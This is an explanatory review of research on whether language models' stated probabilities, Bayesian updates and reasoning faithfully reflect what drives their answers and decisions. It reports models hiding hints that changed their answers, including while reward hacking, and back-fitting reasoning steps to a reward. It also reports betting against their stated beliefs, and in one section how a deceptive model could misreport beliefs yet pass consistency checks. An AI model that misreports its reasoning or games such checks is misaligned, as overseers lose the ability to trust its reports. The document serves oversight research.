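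The system also solves part of the faithfulness problem, because the program calculates the forecast from the recorded likelihoods. An overseer can correct a likelihood, recalculate, and know that the new forecast is what the system would have produced. When a model explains its answer in ordinary prose, the reasons it gives are not guaranteed to determine the answer in this way.

But the model still has to judge each item, and the record doesn't show why it rated one item strong and another weak. It also sees the question every time, so it may already favour an answer and read each item accordingly. Small biases of this kind multiply, so if ten likelihood ratios are each 1.5 times too high, their product is about 58 times too high.

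### Choosing what to ask

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division of labour to decide which evidence to collect. Its main test is 20 Questions, and each turn has four stages.

First, the model lists possible targets. For each one, it judges how likely the answers so far would be if that were the target, and the program discards any target that makes an earlier answer too unlikely. The remaining targets all get the same probability.

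Second, the model suggests questions. Third, the program scores each question by its expected information gain:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the reply now − average uncertainty about the reply if the target were known

In the paper's example, the target is a man born in the 20th century, and the candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because it splits the candidates fairly evenly and the reply is clear for almost all of them. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The reply is about as hard to predict, but knowing who the person is would barely make it easier, so the reply does little to identify him.

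Finally, the program asks the best question and adds the reply to the history.

This isn't full Bayesian updating. A target that only just survives the filter gets as much probability as one that fits every answer perfectly. It still worked very well with the models of the time, and beat simply telling the model to ask good questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points. Choudhury and colleagues also changed parts of the system one at a time. With GPT-4o and animals as targets, the success rates were:

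| Version | Correct after 20 questions |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93% |
| Model judges the target from each possible reply, instead of the reply from each target | 70% |
| Model reasons step by step and asks its own questions | 62% |
| Model asks its own questions | 45% |
| Full system without the filter | 25% |

In the second row, which is the most relevant to stated updates, GPT-4o was more useful when it estimated how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis than when it estimated how likely each hypothesis was given the evidence. This supports asking models for likelihoods, but most questions about animals have definite answers that appear many times in a model's training data, such as whether an elephant is a mammal. It is much harder to know how often healthy people have a particular symptom.

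The program's advantage has shrunk as models have improved. Filbry and colleagues found that BED-LLM no longer consistently beat current reasoning models when they prompted those models to carry out the whole procedure themselves, including listing up to ten animals and calculating the information gain of up to ten questions. Models that can run code can also do much harder calculations, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the protein problems. The case for a separate program therefore depends less on accuracy and more on the record it leaves. Filbry and colleagues required the models to return only their question, so an overseer reading the answer would not have seen the candidates or probabilities behind it.

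### When exact updating makes answers worse

If a model's likelihoods are wrong, combining them correctly can make its answer worse. Chen, Jörke and colleagues study this using what they call the information processing gap, the distance between the posterior a model reaches and the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues describe the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical.

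If a model states a prior of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 6 and a posterior of 85%, Bayes' rule gives 40%, and the divergence of 85% from 40% is about 0.43 (with natural logarithms). The divergence gives less weight to discrepancies near certainty than the residual does. For example, the divergence of 99.9% from 99% is only about 0.007.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the tasks. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world were wrong, so exact updating carried those errors into the answer.

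The clinic case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model uses the correct prior and the correct 90% sensitivity, but assumes that 1% of healthy people test positive when the real figure is 15%. Its likelihood ratio is 90, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 91% instead of the correct 40%. If the model instead answers 50%, perhaps because its training data described many patients with positive tests who turned out to be healthy, the answer contradicts the model's own numbers but is much closer to the truth. Over many such patients, the 50% answer would have a Brier score of 0.25 and the 91% answer about 0.50.

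Models do sometimes state likelihoods this extreme. In one of Vitali and Banaji's studies, nearly all the likelihood ratios were infinite, as in the surgery example. A program that calculated the posterior from these ratios would answer 100%, but about a quarter of GPT-4o's stated posteriors were below 95%.

The evidence is mixed. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes experiment, exact updating usually beat the model's direct answer, though the one-letter format probably made the direct answers unusually bad. So the better method depends on whether the model is worse at estimating likelihoods or at combining them. LEAP's success doesn't clearly favor exact updating either, because its experiments used a modified Bayes' rule that can give evidence less than full weight. At half weight, for example, a likelihood ratio of 36 counts as 6. This protects against inflated ratios, but it also makes the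 answer differ from what the stated numbers imply.

The most accurate answer may therefore not be the one that follows from the written steps. Requiring the answer to follow from them can turn a reasonable 50% into a badly wrong 91%, but an overseer who accepts the 50% is relying on a number that the steps don't explain. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) offers one reason a model's direct answer might draw on more than it writes down. In the early rounds of games with hidden information, the beliefs that researchers read from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs the models stated.

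It seems best to ask for both the model's direct answer and the inputs from which a second answer can be calculated. If the direct answer is 50% and the inputs give 91%, the overseer knows to check the inputs and can easily compare the false-positive rate of 1% with the laboratory's figures. Correcting that rate to 15% gives an answer of 40%, which is better than either original answer. Chen, Jörke and colleagues also suggest using their measure to diagnose problems in systems that rely on models for inference. When nobody has data to check the inputs against, the overseer can still look at past cases to see which of the two answers was usually closer.

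### Training models to update

Developers can train a model to update better instead of relying on a prompt or a program. Qiu and colleagues did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). A simulated user has fixed preferences, unknown to the model, about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted.

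The researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that plays this game using Bayes' rule. It starts by giving each of the 624 possible sets of preferences the same probability. After each round, it rules out every set that would have led to a different choice and divides the probability equally among the rest. It then recommends the flight that best fits the average of the remaining preferences.

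By the last round, the assistant recommended the right flight 81% of the time. Ordinary language models did much worse and often stopped improving after the first round. Van Steenkiste and Linzen say in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

The researchers then trained three small open models on examples of the game, in two ways. In one, the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, they recommended whatever the Bayesian assistant would have guessed, including its many mistakes in the early rounds. Both kinds of training helped, but training on the assistant's guesses consistently helped more than training on the right answers. Models trained on the guesses made the same recommendation as the assistant about 80% of the time. They also did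 better at recommending hotels and at web shopping, although they were trained only on flights.

The models learned more from the assistant's wrong guesses than from right answers, possibly because the guesses depend on evidence the model has seen. In the early rounds, the right answer depends on preferences that the model doesn't yet have enough evidence to infer, so the answer is partly random given that evidence. Van Steenkiste and Linzen hypothesized that copying the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs.

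Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later examined whether the models had learned to update or only to imitate the assistant's choices. Their paper, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, focuses on one of the models, Gemma 2 9B.

| Training of Gemma 2 9B | Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | When it disagreed: probability on the assistant's second choice | When it disagreed: probability on the assistant's last choice |
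|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's guesses | 84% | 52% | 17% |
| Right answers | 69% | 48% | 26% |

The untrained model agreed with the assistant in roughly a third of cases, about as often as someone choosing at random. When the model trained on the assistant's guesses disagreed with the assistant, it was also less likely to favour the flight the assistant considered worst.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The model trained on the assistant's guesses had beliefs closer to the assistant's than the model trained on right answers did. Transferring the first model's beliefs to the second improved the second model's recommendations, though not to the first model's level. Training on the guesses therefore seems to have changed how the model handles evidence, at least to some extent.

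However, the models learned to produce only a flight number. Both trained versions also put more probability on their top choice than the Bayesian assistant did on its own. A model could learn to recommend flights this way and still state poor priors and likelihood ratios when asked. Other methods, such as Atwell and colleagues' BayesSFT and BayesDPO, work on a model's stated probabilities.

### Rewarding the numbers themselves

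Developers can also target stated probabilities with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The choice of reward is important. Suppose the reward for each case is 1 minus its Brier score. For a patient whose true chance of disease is 40%, a model would earn these rewards on average:

| Stated probability | Average reward |
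|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 85% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

The accurate answer earns the most on average, which makes this scoring method a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking rewards lack this property. Suppose the reward were the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For an event with a 40% chance of happening, an answer of 40% would earn 0.52 on average and an answer of 0% would earn 0.60, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

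Mentioning the score in a prompt does not replace training. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that told models their accuracy would be measured with a Brier score, and it made no clear difference.

Training with a proper scoring rule rewards a model for an accurate final probability, but it doesn't directly reward accurate steps. In the clinic case, "prior 10%, ratio 6" and "prior 40%, ratio 1" both lead to 40% and earn the same reward, even though a ratio of 1 wrongly implies that the test is uninformative. Training may therefore make the final answer more reliable without improving the prior or the ratio.

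Suppose the developers notice this and also reward the model when its numbers fit together. The model can earn that reward by reasoning better, but it is easier to work backwards from its answer to a ratio that fits. The residual check then becomes much less useful. For example, if 80% of sound updates and 20% of unsound ones pass the check before training, passing has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the update being sound. If 99% of sound updates and 95% of unsound ones pass after training, the ratio falls to 1.04, so passing is almost no evidence that the update is sound.

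Having a program do the arithmetic doesn't remove the problem if the reward still depends only on the final forecast. Suppose the program always starts from a prior of 50%, when the clinic's real base rate is 10%. To reach the correct 40%, the model has to report a likelihood ratio of 0.67 for a positive test. Training would reward that number, and the program would use it to calculate the forecast, but anyone reading the record would conclude that a positive result is evidence against the disease.

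A better reward would score each number separately. The model would state its prior before seeing the test result, and the training program would score that prior against the share of similar patients who turned out to be ill. The program would score the two likelihoods against how often sick and healthy patients test positive. Back-fitting would then not increase the reward, because the model would have to commit to each number before it had an answer to justify. Developers could also leave some checks out of the reward, such as comparing answers across separate chats, so that passing them would still be evidence of sound reasoning. But scoring the steps requires reliable base rates and error rates for the training cases, and these are often missing for the questions where an overseer most needs the model's estimates.

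## Experiments on whether decisions follow the stated probabilities

A model's stated probabilities can be accurate and coherent but unrelated to its decisions. For example, a model might give a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, and in another chat recommend a treatment that makes sense only if the chance is above 60%. The 10% may be a good estimate, but it doesn't explain the recommendation. A stated probability is more believable as a report of the model's opinion if it explains the model's decisions.

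One decision is rarely enough to show whether a model acts on its stated probability. Treating at 10%, for example, is reasonable for someone with a low enough treatment threshold. Economists who study people get around this by paying participants for accurate probabilities and assuming that they want more money. Nobody can credibly pay a language model, and it is hard to justify assuming that a model has any particular goal. But researchers can ask a model for the probability and the decision in separate chats, so that neither answer affects the other, whereas people remember the number they have just given and may adjust their decision to fit it.

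### Two conditions that assume nothing about the model's goals

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues derive two conditions that the two sets of answers must meet if they come from a near-rational decision maker, whatever it values.

The sufficiency condition says that the stated probability must contain everything the decision reveals about the truth:

P(sick | stated probability, decision) = P(sick | stated probability)

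If a model states a 30% probability of illness for each patient in a group, those it diagnoses should be no more likely to be sick than those it doesn't.

Under the monotonicity condition, decisions must shift in one direction as the stated probability rises. If the only options are treating or not treating, the share of patients treated must either keep rising or keep falling. Shares of 10%, 50% and 90% at low, middle and high probabilities meet the condition, but shares of 10%, 70% and 40% violate it because the share rises and then falls.

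To see where these conditions come from, let u(a, sick) be how good action a is for a sick patient and u(a, healthy) how good it is for a healthy one. For a patient with probability p of being sick:

value of a = p × u(a, sick) + (1 − p) × u(a, healthy)

A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. A near-rational agent chooses how often to take each action to maximise the average value minus a penalty that depends only on those frequencies. One penalty makes the agent choose partly at random when two actions are almost equally good, and another makes it reluctant to depart from its habits.

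In this formula, the patient's details affect the decision only through p. Two patients with the same p are therefore equally likely to be diagnosed, even if only one of them is sick, which gives the sufficiency condition.

For monotonicity, take a lower probability p and a higher one p′. The frequencies q chosen at p must do at least as well there as the frequencies q′ chosen at p′, and the reverse must hold at p′. Adding these two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves:

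(p′ − p) × Σ [q′(a) − q(a)] × [u(a, sick) − u(a, healthy)] ≥ 0

So as the probability rises, the agent must shift towards actions that are relatively better for sick patients.

Together, the two conditions are also enough to show that a near-rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could have produced exactly the same probabilities, decisions and outcomes. If the choices are monotone, there are values and a penalty (defined slightly more loosely) that make the observed frequencies the best choice at every stated probability. Sufficiency then guarantees that an agent who looks only at the stated probability will match the data on sick and healthy patients separately.

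The proof rules out values that depend on the patient's details, because otherwise any behaviour could count as rational if we said that the agent valued whatever it did for each patient. The test is still lenient, because a model that treated fewer patients as its stated probability rose would pass. An agent that preferred treating healthy people would behave the same way.

### A model that knows more than it says

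Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 200 patients. In separate chats, it diagnoses the disease in 80 of them.

| Model's decision | Patients | Stated probability | Actually sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 | 30% | 40 (50%) |
| Does not have it | 120 | 30% | 20 (17%) |
| All | 200 | 30% | 60 (30%) |

The stated probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the patients are sick. But if it reflected all the information the model used in its diagnoses, about 24 of the 80 diagnosed patients would be sick, not 40. The model's decisions must have depended on something in these patients' notes that didn't affect its stated probability.

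The model's decision gives information about whether a patient is sick beyond the stated probability of 30%. The model diagnoses 67% of the sick patients and 29% of the healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.3, so a diagnosis raises the probability of sickness from 30% to 50%. An overseer who predicts each patient's condition from the stated 30% alone has an average squared error of 0.210. Using the decision as well lowers the error by 13%, to 0.183.

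Recalibration can't fix this. It replaces each stated probability with the share of patients given that probability who turned out to be sick, and here that share is already 30%. More generally, patients with the same number before recalibration still share a number afterwards, so the decision still treats them differently despite their identical probabilities.

### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease from hospital records, diabetes from a health survey, and fever and colic from probability models built by a pediatrician. For each task, they sampled 200 cases and asked about each case five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

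The researchers used a statistical measure of how much the decision reveals about the truth once the stated probability is known. By this measure, all 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. To gauge the size of the failures, the researchers trained a program to predict the true condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error.

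| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 combinations. The average improvements for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning could be due to chance.

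The researchers call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but a 5% improvement can mean a noticeable difference in risk between patients. In the invented example, the improvement would be 5% if 34 of the 80 diagnosed patients (43%) and 26 of the other 120 (22%) were sick, although the model would have given everyone a 30% risk. The results for heart disease were also much worse than the averages, even for the stronger models.

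Monotonicity held more often. Choices shifted strictly with the stated probability in nine combinations. In six others, they were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, which allows choices to stay the same over some ranges of probability. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity, so the stated probabilities usually had some connection with the decisions.

Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the sufficiency failures, and in most cases the measured dependence grew. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease, it rose from 0.08 to 0.33. So the failures weren't simply due to the models expressing sound beliefs on the wrong scale.

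These failures could occur even if the models weren't hiding anything, because each chat starts afresh and a model may judge the same patient somewhat differently each time. Repeated answers to the same probability question typically varied by about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model says 30% in one chat, but would have said 45% in the chat where it makes the diagnosis. Its decision then contains information that the 30% lacks, even if it acts exactly on its opinion in each chat. Averaging several stated probabilities for each patient before running the test would show how much of the failure comes from this variation.

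Llama's failures probably have another cause. When the prompt said the probabilities would be scored by squared error, Llama's answers moved by about 22 points, more than twice its normal variation. The other models' answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question.

### Good decisions with incoherent probabilities

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent, using the rule that a prior must be the weighted average of the possible posteriors (the law of iterated expectation). They withheld one of the patient's attributes and compared the model's probability of disease with the average of its probabilities given each possible value of that attribute, weighted by the model's probability for each value.

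Models typically had much larger errors than an ordinary statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. A coherence check, such as the residual or a Dutch book, therefore can't replace comparing a model's numbers with its decisions.

### Betting against a stated belief

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tests decisions by having models bet. It is a revision of the paper that contained the diabetes experiment and tests the same seven models.

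The researchers took questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked each model for its probability, either as a number or through the token probabilities of a one-letter answer. They then showed the model the market's probability, gave it $100 of imaginary money, and asked it to bet according to its own estimate.

The right side depends on whether the model's probability is above or below the market's. If the market says 45% and the model believes 60%, it should bet on "yes". The right amount depends on the goal. To maximise its expected money, the model should bet all $100. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which makes large losses especially bad, it should bet a fraction

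(belief − market) / (1 − market)

which is 0.15 / 0.55 here, or about $27.

No model bet on the side of its stated belief more than 79% of the time in any test condition. In many conditions, the GPT models bet against their beliefs more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting at all would have been.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. The 79% figure doesn't depend on the size of the bet, and nearly all the models could pick the right side when they knew the probability. In a warm-up where the market put a fair coin's chance of heads at 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the underpriced side.

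Models might also defer to the market, which would be sensible because it combines many people's forecasts, but this explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side. A model that starts at 60% and moves partway towards the market's 45% is still above 45% and should still bet on "yes". Deference could produce wrong-sided bets only if the model adopted the market's figure completely. It would then have no basis for choosing a side, but the sample prompts require a bet, so its choice would be arbitrary.

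Noise in a model's estimate could also reverse the correct bet when the estimate is close to the market's. If the model's estimate is 47% and the market's is 45%, an estimate of 44% in the next chat would favor the other side. But arbitrary choices and noise should make a model wrong at most about half the time, so they can't easily explain why some models were wrong more often.

Those models may have confused the underpriced side with the more likely one. If a model gives an event a 10% chance and the market gives it 5%, the right bet is "yes", although the event probably won't happen. A model that bets on the more likely outcome will bet "no". The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake because heads and tails are equally likely.

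The side a model bet on under one goal had a correlation of about 0.9 with the side it bet on under the other, so the bets weren't random. Something fairly stable probably determined them, but the stated probabilities don't describe it.

### Decisions about the model's own ability

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. They showed the model the result of each accepted contract before offering the next.

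All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities. Many of the models were also cautious. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, which was the ideal rate, but its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. A risk-averse decision maker could behave this way, because its decisions depend on how bad a loss would be as well as on the stated probability. To improve these decisions, an overseer should correct the probabilities, since the decisions already followed from them.

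The age of the models alone can't explain the contrast with the betting experiment, because several of the models Barkan and colleagues tested come from the same generation. The contracts were simpler, with no market price to compare with a belief. The models also gave the probability and the decision in the same conversation, so they could have made one fit the other, as they can with priors and posteriors.

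### Backing down when a user objects

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models defend the answers they are confident in. After a model answered a question about code, facts, science or mathematics, the researchers challenged it with a message such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect".

A challenge is evidence, so a model shouldn't always keep its answer. If a user objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the answer being wrong. A model that was 90% confident should fall to 69% and keep its answer, but one that was 70% confident should fall to 37% and look for another. The researchers checked only whether models kept their answers more often when they were more confident, without assuming a particular cutoff. They used a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the share of answers kept always rose with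 confidence.

The correlations were generally positive but moderate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, and the two Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. The results also varied a lot between subjects. When predicting what code would output, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept essentially all its right answers and only 56% of its wrong ones. On graduate-level science questions, it kept 40% of its right answers and 43% of its wrong ones, so a user could infer almost nothing from whether it backed down.

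In an earlier version of the paper, adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity could make this behaviour more consistent. On the science questions, this raised Mistral's correlation from −0.47 to 0.46. The link between confidence and behaviour can therefore change, and training might strengthen it.

A similar experiment offered models a search tool that would reliably give them the right answer to a trivia question. They were supposed to use it only when unsure. Again, most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for Mistral's stated confidence there was practically no relationship. (Experiments on the internal signals behind a refusal to answer give a different view of such choices.)

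Across all the experiments, the average correlation between models' calibration and how consistently they acted on their stated confidence was only 0.17. Seven models are too few to measure this relationship well, but the result gives an overseer no reason to treat good calibration as evidence that a model acts on the confidence it states.

### Correct reports and wrong moves

A model can also describe its situation correctly and then act against that description. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, was asked to find a key and reach a goal in a maze drawn in text. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose to move that way anyway.

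The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to ask which move it preferred and to check its understanding of the maze. They recorded 682 changes in its preferred move. At least one of its six reports about the maze changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). When the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six reports were often still correct.

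This is weaker evidence of a gap between the model's stated beliefs and its decisions than it may seem. The model could locate the walls correctly and still not find the best route, so its choice of route could change while its beliefs about the maze stayed the same. Its moves into walls are harder to explain this way, but three examples are too few to establish how common such failures are. An overseer who checked the model's stated beliefs about the maze would still have missed many of its bad decisions.

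### Newer models and explicit thresholds

The most favourable evidence comes from newer models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder, tests nine models on screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each case, three for its opinion and 13 for a decision. They then looked for one hidden number per case, the model's inferred belief, that would predict all the answers.

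For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one group of answers correctly ranked the answers in the other group in roughly 80–95% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

This approach partly solves the problem of noise between chats because it doesn't rely on one answer. After Smolin and Wilder accounted for the inferred belief, the decisions of highly capable models gave little further information about the truth, with an average violation of the sufficiency condition below 5%. But they inferred the belief from those same decisions, which makes the condition easier to satisfy than it is with a stated probability alone. The prompts also asked the model to reason before each answer, so newer models may not be the only reason for the improvement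 over earlier studies.

In the same experiments, some prompts made the test stricter by specifying when to act. One version told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another described missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that would win four points if the patient was sick and lose one otherwise. In all three, the model should use the same threshold for screening or betting, which the treatment threshold formula gives as 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

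GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the most capable models tested, came closest to following the specified thresholds. When the decision was presented as a bet, weaker models often acted only at a higher probability. Caution about losses might explain this pattern, which is another reason not to treat the older models' bets as a direct measure of their beliefs. It also suggests that an overseer should test a model on the kind of decision it will make in use.

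### Misreporting that the tests would miss

Passing the tests by Yamin and colleagues shows only that a model's decisions are compatible with its stated beliefs. The researchers warn that a sophisticated model could still pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

A model could pass even with a crude distortion, such as acting on its real estimates but always stating half of them, so that 20% becomes 10% and 80% becomes 40%. Patients with the same stated probability would still have the same real estimate, so the decision would add no information beyond the stated probability. Higher stated probabilities would still go with more diagnoses. Both conditions would hold, and the model would just look willing to diagnose at low probabilities.

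The overseer could expose this model by setting an explicit threshold. If told to screen everyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, the model would also screen patients for whom it had stated 10%. A more careful deceptive model could act on its false numbers, so that its decisions matched its statements. To catch that, the overseer would need to know how many of the patients were actually sick.

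These experiments compared decisions with a single probability, which corresponds to the posterior in a stated update. None tested a complete update, with a stated prior and likelihood ratio as well. A model could act on its posterior every time and still have chosen the prior and likelihood ratio afterwards to fit it.

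## Experiments on whether models report what swayed them

An overseer can check a stated likelihood ratio of 6 against the laboratory's figures, but this doesn't show whether the test moved the model's answer by a factor of 6. To find that out, researchers have to measure the evidence's influence separately from the model's report of it.

Researchers have two ways to test whether models report what swayed them. The first is to change something in the question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the model mentions the reason. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was more qualified for a nursing job. It chose candidate B, a woman, 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality,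 but never gender.

The second is to have the model make many choices and estimate statistically how heavily it weighed each feature. The researchers then ask the model for its weights and compare. The usual statistical method, logistic regression, has the same form as Bayes' rule in logarithms:

log(odds of choosing A) = constant + sum of (weight × A's advantage on each feature)

The constant corresponds to the prior, and each product to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the weight on safety is 0.9 and option A is two steps safer than option B, the product is 1.8, which multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 6. The match isn't exact, because these are the odds that the model makes a choice rather than the odds that a claim is true, but the fitted weight still measures how far a feature moved the answer.

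### Hints that change the answer

Most experiments of the first kind use multiple-choice questions. The researcher asks a question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is probably the reason, and the researcher checks whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used biased prompts to show that written reasoning could leave out what had influenced an answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

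Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer. Across 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and varied little with model size.

Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the stricter one, a judge model decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, any reasoning with a telltale phrase such as "the professor believes" counted as acknowledgement, and three judge models assessed the rest.

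| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

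The professor's row is the most relevant to stated updates. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases the judge found that their reasoning didn't depend on the professor's opinion, even though that opinion had apparently changed their answer. In a stated update, this would be like listing the opinion as evidence but giving it a likelihood ratio close to 1. An overseer who checks only whether the record mentions every influence would miss this error.

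In some of the cases without an acknowledgement, the hint may have had no influence, because models also change their answers for no particular reason. If 6% of answers changed at random and a third of those landed on the hinted option, this would account for about 120 of the 650 cases in the first row. Excluding those cases would raise the strict rate in that row to about 44%.

The rates also depend on how blatant the hint is. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young thinks more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain part of the gap. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) used a casual remark instead, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". After a correction for answers that switched by chance, Qwen3.5-9B named the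 remark as a reason 22.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12.0%. These are small models, but a casual remark is closer than a leaked answer key to what a real user or colleague would write.

Luo and colleagues then told the models to ignore the user's opinion and decide on the evidence alone. The acknowledgement rates fell to 1.9% and 0%. The instruction probably reduced the opinion's influence, since another measure of faithfulness improved. But when the opinion still changed the answer, the models almost never said so. Telling a model to ignore an opinion may therefore make it harder to detect when the opinion has influenced its answer.

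### The reasoning and the final answer

Young also searched for acknowledgements of the hint in the models' reasoning and in the final answers that users see. The search used only keywords, so the figures are approximate, but the difference is large. The models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning and 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young describes this as suppression. A more innocent possibility is that final answers are short, and a model that has settled on option B writes only "B" and a sentence of justification. Either explanation makes stated updates less trustworthy, because a model normally writes them in its final answer. An overseer should also read the reasoning if the developer makes it available.

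In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report an influence on their reasoning when asked directly. They asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave Einstein out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence. Some of the inserted reasons were extreme ("I hate human"), while others were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

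| Model | Still listed the item, extreme reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Still listed the item, plausible reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

The models usually gave a respectable reason, such as Einstein overshadowing other scientists, instead of the inserted one. They apparently still had access to the inserted text, because one of the replies that disclosed it described an irrational instruction in the model's private reasoning.

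The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report asking a follow-up question for every sample with an inserted reason, which would include samples where the model listed Einstein anyway and so had no omission to explain. If so, DeepSeek-R1's 35% could be as high as 63% among the answers that changed. Even then, the rates for extreme reasons would stay below 20% for all three models. Models may withhold these reasons because their training discourages hateful text, but an overseer would particularly want to know about them.

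Hao and colleagues tested only open models, because the developers of closed models don't publish the models' full reasoning. The leading models may disclose more or less than the ones tested.

### An update that leaves out the hint

Suppose a patient has a 10% prior probability of pneumonia and three findings: a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in the chest. A model assesses the case twice, the second time with an added note that a colleague is fairly sure it is pneumonia.

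| | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 10% |
| Fever: ratio | 2 | 3 |
| Cough: ratio | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Crackles: ratio | 2 | 3.6 |
| Product of the ratios | 6 | 27 |
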